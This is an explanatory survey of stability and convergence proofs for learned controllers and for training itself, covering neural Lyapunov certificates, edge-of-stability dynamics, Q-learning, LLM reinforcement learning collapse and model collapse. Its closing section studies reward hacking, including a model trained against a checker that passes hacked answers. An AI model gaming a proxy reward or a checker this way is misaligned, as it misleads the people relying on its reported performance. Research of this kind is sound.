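Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for cubic systems, so no efficient algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. Korda's *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (September 2026) proved that no algorithm can decide stability for all polynomial systems, as Vladimir Arnold had conjectured. For each number n, Korda constructs a system that is stable exactly when a certain fixed program halts on input n. An algorithm that decided stability would therefore also decide which inputs make the program halt, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorem. Stability is undecidable even with only five state variables, and global asymptotic stability is undecidable too.

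No tool can therefore decide stability for every system. Checking a given V is more tractable, though Yarbrough and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-complete when V is a ReLU network. A single state where V fails is enough to refute it quickly, but every known method for confirming a correct V can take exponential time in the worst case.

### Hyperlyve

Hyperlyve, the tool that Yarbrough and colleagues built, uses the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Each ReLU switches on or off across a surface, and together these surfaces divide the domain into regions with flat sides. Within each region V is linear, so its lowest value is at a corner, and the program can check that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners. The gradient of V is also constant within a region, so branch-and-bound only has to bound the plant's equations to check the decrease condition. A general verifier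 has to bound V and the plant together, which makes its bounds looser. Hyperlyve finds the regions by starting in one and crossing its faces into the neighbours, and it checks many regions in parallel.

The table gives the time in seconds to train and verify a certificate, with a limit of one hour. Fossil and LyZNet are earlier tools that rely on a logic solver, and the last column is for a method by Li and colleagues that uses α,β-CROWN.

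| System | States | Hyperlyve | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system above, box of ±10 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 225 | 410 |
| The same, x₁ up to ±100 | 2 | 19 | timed out | 175 | timed out |
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 11 | 703 | 318 | 595 |
| Robot arm, neural controller | 4 | 3,194 | timed out | timed out | no usable certificate |
| Epidemic on a network | 3 | 7 | 3 | 150 | not run |
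| Epidemic on a network | 10 | 77 | timed out | not run | not run |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. The ten-state epidemic model took 77 seconds, but the four-state arm took 53 minutes because its joints affect each other through complicated trigonometric terms. The epidemic model also has no controller, so the arm is better evidence about learned control. The arm's controller has four layers of 64 neurons, and the certificate covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the resting position and joint speeds up to 22.5 degrees per second.

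Verification took only a small part of those 53 minutes. Hyperlyve checked a finished certificate for the arm in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the two leading tools at VNN-COMP, each ran for an hour on a graphics processor without an answer. The loop slows down towards the end because the remaining violations are harder to find. All three tools found a violation in an early candidate for the arm within three seconds. In a late candidate with a single violating region left, Hyperlyve needed 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN needed 53 minutes and Vibecheck timed out. Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample from every violating region, 545 of them for the early candidate, which gives the next round of training many more examples to learn from.

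### The hole at the origin

At the equilibrium dV/dt is zero, and very close to it dV/dt is so small that rounding errors can hide its sign. Verifiers therefore leave out a small zone around the origin. Hyperlyve omits states whose coordinates are all within 10⁻⁶ of zero. The excluded zone has a radius of about 10⁻⁴ in Fossil, 10⁻² in LyZNet and 0.1, in rescaled units, in the work of Li and colleagues.

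The proof does not cover the inside of this hole, so the equilibrium may even be unstable. Suppose a point circles the origin at a steady rate while its distance r from the origin follows dr/dt = r(10⁻¹⁴ − r²). The function V = r² decreases wherever r is above 10⁻⁷, so a verifier that skips everything below 10⁻⁶ finds no violation. But a point that starts closer than 10⁻⁷ moves outward, so the origin is unstable and the state ends up circling it forever. For a robot arm, an orbit of a ten-millionth of a radian is harmless, but with a hole of radius 0.1 the proof could miss a visible wobble.

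Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, close the hole with algebra. They add a quadratic term to the network and choose it, using the linear approximation of the plant at the equilibrium, so that

dV/dt = −α|x|² + (terms that shrink faster than |x|²).

Bounds on the derivatives of the plant and the network then give a radius within which the first term dominates, so the solver only has to check states outside that radius. The method requires a stable linear approximation, which the circling point does not have.

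### Contraction metrics

A Lyapunov function measures progress towards one resting point. If the target keeps moving, it is often more useful to prove that all trajectories approach one another. A contraction metric does this by assigning to each state x a matrix M(x) that measures small gaps: the squared length of a gap δ is δᵀM(x)δ. With A for the matrix of f's partial derivatives and Ṁ for the rate at which M changes along a trajectory, the condition is

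Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM ≼ 0,

where ≼ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues of M lie between a and b, every small gap then shrinks at least as fast as √(b/a) · e^(−λt). For the drone of the first section, A = −2 and M = 1 satisfy the condition with λ = 2. Two such drones with the same target height converge on each other at that rate, even in a steady wind that holds both of them off target.

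Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, trains such matrices in the same kind of loop and identifies one way the loop can stall. The verifier tests a grid of points and requires a safety margin to cover the gaps between them. If training uses a smaller margin, the loss can reach zero on a valid metric that the verifier keeps rejecting, and training then stops changing the metric. Preciado therefore ties the training margin to the verifier's, although this did not lead to more certificates in matched experiments. On the polynomial benchmark and the smallest domain of a physical model, a constant matrix was enough, so no neural network was needed.

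The bound on the distance between nearby trajectories extends to two distant ones only if a path connecting their starting points stays in the verified region as all its points move under the system's dynamics. Keeping just the two trajectories inside the region is not enough.

### Certificates for connected systems

A line of cars is string stable if disturbances do not grow from one car to the next. Each car can be stable on its own without the line being string stable. If every car amplifies the speed variations of the car ahead by 5 per cent, the fiftieth car's speed varies about eleven times as much as the first car's.

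Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train a function Vᵢ for each vehicle i such that, from one time step to the next,

Vᵢ(next) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼ Vⱼ(now) + ψ|dᵢ|.

The sum runs over the vehicle itself and the neighbours that influence it, and dᵢ is the outside disturbance. The coefficients γᵢⱼ for each vehicle must add up to at most 1 − ε. This is a small-gain condition, a limit on mutual amplification that keeps input-to-state stable systems stable when they feed back into one another. Let W be the largest Vᵢ in the line and D the largest disturbance. Then W(next) ≤ (1 − ε)W(now) + ψD, and after k steps W is at most

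(1 − ε)ᵏ W(0) + ψD/ε.

The length of the line does not appear in this bound. Vehicles with the same dynamics and the same arrangement of neighbours can also share a certificate, so the program only has to verify one of each kind. The program certified a simulated line of 50 vehicles in 1,108 seconds, the same time as for 10. Training and verifying all 50 from scratch did not finish in four hours.

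In simulation, the original controllers amplified a slow speed wave of 7 metres per second by a factor of up to 4.6 between neighbouring vehicles. After certified retraining, the largest factor was 0.993. But Zhou and colleagues use a car-following model to represent the vehicles with human drivers, so the theorem also depends on an assumption about how people drive.

### Certificates written by language models

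A language model can also propose V as a formula. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), Cao, Song and colleagues give a model the system's equations and split the conditions on its proposed certificate into separate statements. For each statement, SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of formulas has a solution, look for a state that violates it. If a solver proves that no such state exists, the statement holds. If the solvers run out of time or give only an approximate answer, a second agent tries to write a proof in Lean. The statement is fixed in advance and the agent may write only the proof, so it cannot prove something easier instead.

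The system certified 81 of 105 problems, which included both stability problems and safety problems that require barrier functions. Without feedback from the checkers, it certified 63. Of the 81 certificates, SMT solvers alone could confirm 59 and Lean alone could confirm 64. The solvers could confirm the certificates for every polynomial system, usually in seconds. Lean took many minutes but could handle more of the systems with terms such as cosines.

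Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five earlier methods. These methods had produced certificates for 19 of the 51 problems that at least one of them supports, but under their own conditions, some of which omit the origin or allow a numerical tolerance. Under the exact conditions, 11 of the 19 passed, four failed and four were inconclusive. A buyer should therefore ask which conditions the checker tested.

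Faster proofs let an engineer recertify a controller after each round of retraining, or compare controllers by the size of their certified regions. They don't make the assumptions more accurate. Lean, for example, can check that a theorem follows from the plant's equations, but not that the equations describe the machine.

### How a valid proof fails in use

A stability proof stops applying if the state leaves the domain where the proof holds. In the worked example, V decreases throughout the box from −10 to 10, yet a trajectory that starts at the corner (10, 10) leaves the box and reaches x₁ = 8,100. It returns only because the system's equations hold everywhere. A model fitted to data from inside the box may be wrong outside it, so it can't guarantee that the trajectory would return.

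Bechihi and Kapnopoulos explain that if V decreases throughout a set of the form V ≤ c, that set is a proven part of the region of attraction, because a trajectory that starts in it cannot leave. For V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂², the largest such set that fits in the box has c = ln 101, or about 4.6. It covers 12 per cent of the box and contains no state with x₂ above 2.15. Yarbrough and colleagues see it as an advantage of Hyperlyve that it certifies the whole box, while some rival tools certify a smaller region of attraction. These are different kinds of result, because showing that V decreases throughout the box does not prove that the state will stay in the box.

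The plant can also differ from the model. Adding a constant push of 1.5 to the second equation gives dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 1.5. Then x₂ settles at 1.5, the first equation becomes dx₁/dt = 0.5x₁, and x₁ grows without limit unless it is exactly zero. The original system is globally asymptotically stable and the proof is correct, but the proof does not cover the push. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) therefore requires V to decrease under every disturbance up to a stated size, which makes both training and verification considerably harder.

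The same problem arises when engineers learn the model from data. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a program first identifies the plant from recorded measurements and then trains and verifies a controller on the identified model. Carrying such a result over to the real plant takes a bound on the model's error. Preciado gives an explicit one for contraction. If the matrix in the contraction condition has all its eigenvalues at or below −η, the metric remains valid for the real plant as long as

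η > μ₁δ₀ + 2bδ₁.

Here δ₀ bounds the error in f, δ₁ bounds the error in f's derivatives, and μ₁ measures how quickly M varies from state to state. For the drone with k = 2, requiring a rate of λ = 0.5 gives η = −(−4 + 1) = 3. Since M is 1 everywhere, the condition reduces to δ₁ < 1.5, so the real drone's gain can be anywhere between 0.5 and 3.5.

Measurements alone cannot determine δ₁, because a model can closely match every recorded point and still have the wrong slope between them. Zhou and colleagues have the same problem. Their safety margin for model error uses a limit on how sharply the real plant's behaviour can change, and they assume this limit is known from physics. The arm's certificate also assumes exact masses, because the constant torque that holds the arm up against gravity is calculated from them. If the arm picks up a tool, it no longer balances at the certified equilibrium.

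Finally, the controller's measurement of the state may be wrong. Suppose the term −x₂ in the worked system comes from a controller that measures x₂ and commands −x₂. If its sensor reads 1.5 too low, the command is −(x₂ − 1.5), which produces the same equation as the push, and x₁ again grows without limit. The constant error destroys stability here, whereas the false altimeter reading only made the drone hover at the wrong height. The system tolerates only constant errors below 1. If a neural network estimates x₂ from a camera image, the stability proof therefore needs a bound on the estimate's error. A robustness certificate does not provide this bound, because it does not show that the original estimate was right.

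## Checking that training converges

A stability certificate covers one fixed set of weights, so an engineer needs a new certificate after every round of training. Training is also a dynamical system, in which the weights are the state and each update changes them. Mathematicians have proved that several kinds of training converge, but training large networks violates many of the assumptions in those proofs.

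### Gradient descent and its step size

Gradient descent lowers a loss L by repeatedly moving the weights downhill with the update w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size, or learning rate. Suppose there is a single weight and the loss is L = 5w², whose curvature (second derivative) is 10. The gradient is 10w, so each step multiplies w by 1 − 10η. With η = 0.19 the factor is −0.9, so each step overshoots the minimum at zero but lands 10 per cent closer to it, and after 50 steps half a per cent of the error remains. With η = 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is 117 times its starting size. The border between convergence and divergence is η = 2/10, or in general 2 divided by the curvature.

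With many weights, the direction with the greatest curvature limits the step size. That curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, is called the sharpness S. Small steps make slow progress in flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.01, a step size of 0.19 removes only 0.19 per cent of the error per step, so engineers prefer the largest step size at which training still converges.

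For a general loss, the standard theorem assumes that the sharpness never exceeds some bound β. Each step then satisfies

L(next) ≤ L − η(1 − ηβ/2)|∇L|²,

so the loss falls whenever η is below 2/β and the gradient is not zero. If η = 1/β, adding up T steps shows that the smallest squared gradient so far is at most 2β(L₀ − L_min)/T. This proves only that the gradient gets close to zero at some step, and the gradient is also zero at a saddle point. Exponential convergence to a unique minimum needs strong convexity, meaning that the curvature is at least some m > 0 in every direction. Neural networks do not have that property.

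### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that networks also break the assumption about β, and in a regular way. When they trained networks on the full training set at every step, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss would diverge above 2/η. The networks' weights did begin to swing with growing amplitude, and the loss jumped, but it then kept falling unevenly over the long run. When they cut the step size η from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started to rise again until it reached the new limit of 300.

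A small enough step satisfies the theorem, but it may be impractically small. With infinitesimal steps, the sharpness of one image classifier rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so its step size would have to stay below 0.0009.

A loss with two weights shows how training can survive at the edge:

L(w, s) = ½sw² − 0.01s.

Here s is the curvature in the w direction, and the second term makes the loss fall as s grows. With η = 0.2, each step multiplies w by 1 − 0.2s and adds 0.2(0.01 − ½w²) to s. While w is tiny, s rises slowly past the limit of 10, and w then oscillates with growing amplitude. Once w² exceeds 0.02, the amount added to s is negative, so s falls. Starting from w = 0.001 and s = 10, s climbs to about 10.3 and the oscillations in w reach an amplitude of about 0.5. These bring s down to about 9.7, where the oscillations die away until the next cycle.

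Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, make the same argument for losses in general. At a point displaced by x along the steepest direction, the gradient contains the extra term ½x²∇S, so a downhill step on the loss is also a downhill step on the sharpness. Averaging over the swings gives a smooth equation,

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

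where σ² is the variance of the swings. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at 2/η, and in the two-weight example it is 0.02. The equation closely tracks real training runs, but its derivation is informal, and nobody has explained in general why sharpness rises in the first place. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extend the equation to Adam, the family of optimisers behind most large models. Rigorous convergence proofs at the edge cover much narrower cases, such as the losses of the form l(xy), with two weights x and y, in *Product-Stability* (2026).

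Language models train on small random batches. According to *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), a sharpness computed on the batches then hovers at 2/η, and training can be unstable even when the sharpness of the full loss is below that limit. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs less computation, which finds the smallest step along the current update that would raise the loss. The test takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and it shows curvature rising during the training of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

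In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated training on a quadratic approximation of the loss. They always found directions of negative curvature in language models with up to 787 million parameters. Along these directions, the error in the simulation grows with each step, whatever the learning rate, so no learning rate meets the classical condition. After they compensated for this, the simulation for one illustrative run stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Most checkpoints showed a similar threshold near the actual rate, except when the rate had decayed or the batches were small.

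A developer who cites the standard theorem for such a run is relying on assumptions that don't hold. A falling loss curve is good evidence about that run but weaker evidence about the next one with a different learning rate.

### Noise and shrinking steps

A random batch gives a noisy gradient, and a constant step never averages the noise away. Suppose a program estimates a mean from samples z by the rule x ← x + α(z − x). With α = 0.1, the estimate fluctuates forever, with a standard deviation 0.23 times that of a single sample. Stochastic approximation, the theory of such noisy iterations, therefore lets the step α_t shrink over time under the Robbins–Monro conditions:

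Σα_t = ∞ and Σα_t² < ∞.

The first condition lets the iteration move any distance from a bad starting point. The second keeps the total variance of the noise finite. Steps of 1/t satisfy both and produce the ordinary average. Steps of 1/t² shrink so fast that, if the rule starts at t = 2, half of the initial error never disappears.

### Why Q-learning converges

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with each further step discounted by a factor γ below 1. The correct table Q* satisfies Q* = TQ*, where T is the Bellman operator:

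(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) max_b Q(s′, b).

Here r is the reward and p is the probability of reaching s′ next. Suppose two tables differ by at most e in every entry. Their maxima over b then also differ by at most e. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γe. So T is a contraction, and applying it repeatedly to any table converges to Q*. With γ = 0.9, 44 applications reduce the largest error to below 1 per cent of its initial value.

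Q-learning does this without knowing p. After each observed transition it updates a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α_t[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean that the table of Q-values converges to Q* with probability 1. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed rule for choosing actions during learning, and step sizes of 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1. The chain of visited state-action pairs must also be irreducible, meaning it can get from any pair to any other, and aperiodic, meaning its returns to a pair are not restricted to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. A computer-checked proof is useful here because some published convergence proofs in this field have turned out to be wrong.

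Zhang's proof uses the Lyapunov function ½‖Q − Q*‖_p². T contracts the largest entry of the error, but the largest entry is not smooth, so the proof uses the p-norm, which approaches it as p grows. If the program visits 100 state-action pairs equally often and γ = 0.9, the average contraction factor per step is only 0.999, because each update changes one entry in a hundred. The argument then works only for p above about 4,600.

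The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Q* is optimal only for the reward supplied, which may not reflect what the designer wants. The theorem also requires a fixed environment, so it does not cover environments where other programs are learning at the same time.

### How approximation makes learning diverge

A table is impractical when there are millions of states, so programs approximate the values with a formula or a network. This can destroy the contraction. Let two states have estimated values w and 2w, with no rewards anywhere, so that the correct w is 0. The first state always leads to the second. Updating only the first state, with γ = 0.9 and a step of 0.1, gives

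w ← w + 0.1(0.9 · 2w − w) = 1.08w.

After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times larger. Each update raises the first value towards the second, but both depend on w, so the target rises by more than the estimate does.

Updates at the second state counteract this. If that state leads back to itself, as in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), each update there multiplies w by 0.96. A program that follows the system's own motion visits the first state once and then stays in the second, so w converges. With small steps and a steady mix of updates, w diverges if more than a third of the updates are at the first state, which can easily happen with a log of old data. In the lecture note's version, with γ = 0.99 and 99 per cent of the data from the first state, w grows exponentially for any small fixed step.

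Training may fail to converge when it combines approximation, updating from the program's own estimates (bootstrapping), and learning from data with a different distribution than the program's own behaviour would produce (off-policy learning). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Baird's six-state counterexample from 1995 and notes that any two of these are safe together. The backgammon program TD-Gammon used approximation and bootstrapping but learned from its own play.

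Some remedies come with proofs. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) preserves the contraction by restricting the approximation to averages that never enlarge an error. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) reports a provably stable variant that caps the estimates and computes its targets from a separate copy of the weights. Deep Q-networks also use such a copy and a store of past experience, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits their success to stability in practice, without a general proof.

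*Linear $Q$-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* (2025) proves that the weights of Q-learning with a linear formula approach a bounded set, contrary to a common belief. This is consistent with the two-state example because the theorem lets the choice of actions change with the weights, while the example fixes the data in advance. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the weights converge to a limit.

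### Collapse in the training of language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. The model writes answers, a checker scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. No convergence theorem covers this process, and a run can improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse.

One cause of instability in reinforcement learning is a mismatch between the programs that generate answers and compute gradients. To save time, a separate inference engine generates the answers, while a training engine computes the gradients. Both use the same weights but round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect with an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for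 bit. In a model with 30 billion parameters, the run with a standard inference engine began to degrade after step 280. Its reward on held-out problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the matched run reached 0.534.

The usual warning signs can fail to appear when training starts to collapse. In a run that updated a smaller model several times on each batch of answers, the training reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps and later to almost zero, while the matched run stayed at about 0.93. Yet a standard measure of how far each update had moved the model stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps.

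*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why small differences in token probabilities matter. The reward is for a whole answer, so an exact correction multiplies one probability ratio per token, (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…, but the usual method approximates this product as 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + …. For 1,000 tokens with every δ equal to 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. With every δ equal to 0.001, they are 2.72 and 2. Real differences have both signs and partly cancel, but they grow when the weights change after the model has written an answer. They also grow in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used.

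Exact correction weights each token's gradient by k, the training engine's probability divided by the inference engine's, so a few very large weights can dominate an update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the mismatch in a mixture-of-experts model as a ratio of odds. The mean ratio was 7, but the mean of its square was 9.2 million. Their bound on the error of a corrected update is more than twenty times the corresponding figure without correction. They therefore cap k at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and λ is a constant. The cap introduces some bias but bounds the variance. On three models, it gave the best average over five mathematics benchmarks among the methods they compared.

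Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, propose removing the mismatch at its source by switching from the common number format BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 is more precise, with 1.00098 as the next value after 1, compared with 1.0078 in BF16. The switch made training more stable in their tests across several algorithms and models. They object that existing corrections add about 25 per cent to the computation needed for training and still optimise the model for the training engine, although users get outputs from the inference engine.

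Corrections fared better in the matched-engine experiments. Capping token weights and discarding whole answers with too much accumulated mismatch came close to the matched run, but choosing the thresholds is largely guesswork without such a run for comparison. Zheng's team spent hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the best remedy depends on the number of updates per batch. Correction alone was the most stable with one update, but with several they also had to limit the size of updates and reuse the original choice of subnetworks. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes during training and that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it at a safe level.

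The matched-engine comparison is the strongest evidence here because it changes only one thing. It shows that rounding differences alone can cause a collapse, but not that they cause most collapses. Its experiments are also mainly on mathematics. The theory covers even less, since Yu and colleagues bound only the error of a single gradient estimate and don't analyze how a whole training run behaves.

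### Retraining on data the model has influenced

Deployed models change the data that developers later train them on. Suppose a website's price forecasts influence sellers, so that the average sale price, in thousands of pounds, is 100 + 0.5θ when the forecast is θ. If the first forecast is 100 and each retraining sets the forecast to the latest average, the forecasts go from 100 to 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, approaching 200. If the multiplier were 1.1 instead of 0.5, each change would be 10 per cent larger than the last, and the forecasts would grow without limit.

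The theory of performative prediction generalises this. Repeated retraining converges exponentially to a unique stable point if

ε < m/β.

Here ε bounds how far the data shift when the parameters change, m is the strong convexity of the loss, and β measures how fast the loss's gradient changes with the data or the parameters. With the loss ½(θ − z)², where z is a sale price, m and β are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that this threshold is sharp. The original *Performative Prediction* (2020) proved that strong convexity is also necessary, however weak the model's influence. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the convexity requirement but needs a stricter condition on how the data respond.

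Decisions with a cut-off violate the condition, because a tiny change in a prediction can cause a jump in behaviour. For example, if an app forecasts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. The retrained app then forecasts a clear road, drivers return, and the jam appears. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

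### Model collapse

Generative models influence their future training data directly when their output ends up in it. A simple example is a normal distribution fitted to 100 real numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The model generates new numbers, the developer fits the next model to them, and repeats this for 500 generations. One can calculate the expected variance and the typical error of the mean for different choices of training data.

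| Data for each new model | Variance | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the previous model | 0.007 | 1.0 |
| 90 from the previous model, 10 new real ones | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| All earlier data plus 100 from the previous model | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 50,000 real numbers, for comparison | 1.00 | 0.0045 |

In the first row, each fit loses 1 per cent of the variance on average, so the model eventually produces nearly identical numbers. In the third row, new data make up only 1/t of the total in generation t. The variance lost in each generation is then proportional to 1/t², and the sum of these losses is finite, as in the Robbins–Monro conditions.

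The table also helps explain a dispute, described in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), over whether accumulating data keeps training stable or merely delays collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a risk much larger than that of training on the same amount of natural data. The third row has collapsed under that definition, since its error is nearly 30 times that of the fourth, but it has not collapsed if the term means that variety disappears.

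Real models also make errors that a normal distribution fitted to normal data does not. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error: limited samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training. The table includes only the first. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a 10 per cent share of fresh data did not stop the model's distribution from spreading out further with each generation. Under current theory, as summarised in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows. Even accumulation needs regularity assumptions. A developer who claims to be safe from collapse should therefore state the share of real data in each generation and how to tell which data are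 real.

### Algorithmic stability

In learning theory, a training algorithm is called uniformly stable with constant τ if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any possible example by at most τ. This sense of "stability" is unrelated to convergence, but it implies that the expected gap between test loss and training loss is also at most τ.

The proof swaps one training example for a fresh one from the same source. The two are statistically interchangeable, so the expected loss on the fresh example equals the expected loss on the original example when the model trains on the fresh one instead. By definition, this swap changes the loss by at most τ.

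For example, let the model be the average of n numbers between 0 and 1, with squared error as the loss. Replacing one number moves the average by at most 1/n and the loss by at most 2/n. With 1,000 numbers, the expected gap is at most 0.002.

Gradient descent on random single examples has this property under strict conditions. Assume that each example's loss is convex, has a gradient no larger than G and has sharpness at most β, and that the step η is at most 2/β. Run the algorithm on two datasets that differ in one of n examples, drawing the same positions each time. When both runs draw a shared example, the distance between their weights does not grow. When they draw the differing one, which happens once in n steps on average, it grows by at most 2ηG. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, so the expected difference in loss is at most

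2ηG²T/n.

With G = 1, η = 0.01, 10,000 steps and 100,000 examples, the bound is 0.002. It grows with the number of steps, which is one argument for stopping early. But it holds only for convex losses and step sizes of at most 2/β, so it does not apply to deep networks trained at the edge of stability.

Convergence and algorithmic stability are independent. A program that outputs the same model whatever its data has τ = 0 but learns nothing, while one that memorises its training set can converge to zero training loss and still do no better than chance on new examples. The bound also assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training data. In the price example, it would cover sales made under the old forecast but not sales that the new forecast influences.

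## Reward hacking and what a convergence proof leaves out

Every convergence theorem in the previous section concerns the quantity that training optimises. For the drone, that quantity was also the goal, because its owner wants a height error of zero. Developers of language models want correct and helpful answers, but they can train only on a proxy reward, such as a score from another model or the result of an automatic test. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving what the designer wants, or while making it worse. A training run can meet every condition of a convergence theorem and still end in reward hacking, and optimising the proxy more effectively can make the result worse.

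### A run that converges to bad answers

Suppose training changes only the length of a model's answers. Let x be the length in standard deviations above the starting model's average, with a standard normal distribution at the start of training. Raters like fuller answers, and the developer has learned the proxy reward x from typical examples. The true value of an answer is x − x²/4. The proxy and the true value are nearly equal near the average, but beyond x = 2 extra length lowers the true value.

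Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new model's answers. Shifting the average length by m costs a KL divergence of m²/2. With a penalty weight of 0.2, training therefore maximises

m − 0.2 · m²/2 = m − 0.1m².

The curvature is 0.2 everywhere, so gradient ascent with any step size below 10 converges exponentially to the only maximum, m = 5. The average true value, relative to the starting model, is m − m²/4, which peaks at m = 2 and returns to zero at m = 4. With a step size of 1, the run reaches m = 1.8 after two steps, which is nearly ideal. From the eighth step on, the answers are worse on average than before training, and the run converges to a true value 1.25 below the start.

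### When a checker accepts wrong answers

An automatic check may accept wrong answers, even though it can seem safer than a learned score. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call such answers hacks in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* and analyse how training spreads them. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training on checked answers described earlier.) Under gradient ascent with infinitesimal steps, the acceptance rate A changes at the rate |∇A|², so it never falls. But A counts both correct answers and hacks, so this result doesn't show which of them is growing.

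Let c be the probability of a correct answer, h that of a hack, and q = h/(c + h) the share of hacks among accepted answers. Moya and colleagues' equation for the balance between the two is

d/dt ln(h/c) = A(1 − A) · [(s_H − s_C)·(s_C − s_N) + q|s_H − s_C|²],

where s_H, s_C and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers. The first term in the brackets is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour hacks even more. The second is never negative and grows with q, so hacking can feed on itself.

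In the simplest case, there is one prompt with three possible answers, one of each kind. Each answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The brackets then reduce to 2q − 1. If hacks start as more than half of the accepted answers, their share keeps growing, acceptance approaches 100 per cent and correctness approaches zero. If they start as less than half, the same training gradually eliminates them.

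In a real model all answers share the same weights, so that simple threshold does not apply. Moya and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest were wrong. After 20 rounds of training, 99.4 per cent of the answers to test prompts passed the check, but 2.2 per cent were correct.

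### Hackable pairs of rewards

It would help to know in advance which proxies are safe to optimise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

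J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ belongs to the proxy and J₂ to the goal, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner prefers the reverse. The proxy and the owner's true reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Any gain in proxy reward is then worth at least 1 to the owner, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the owner never ends up worse off.

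That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might always clean the kitchen and also clean the attic 40 per cent of the time, while another cleans only the attic, and only half the time. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy reward from 0.4 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1.4 to 0.5.

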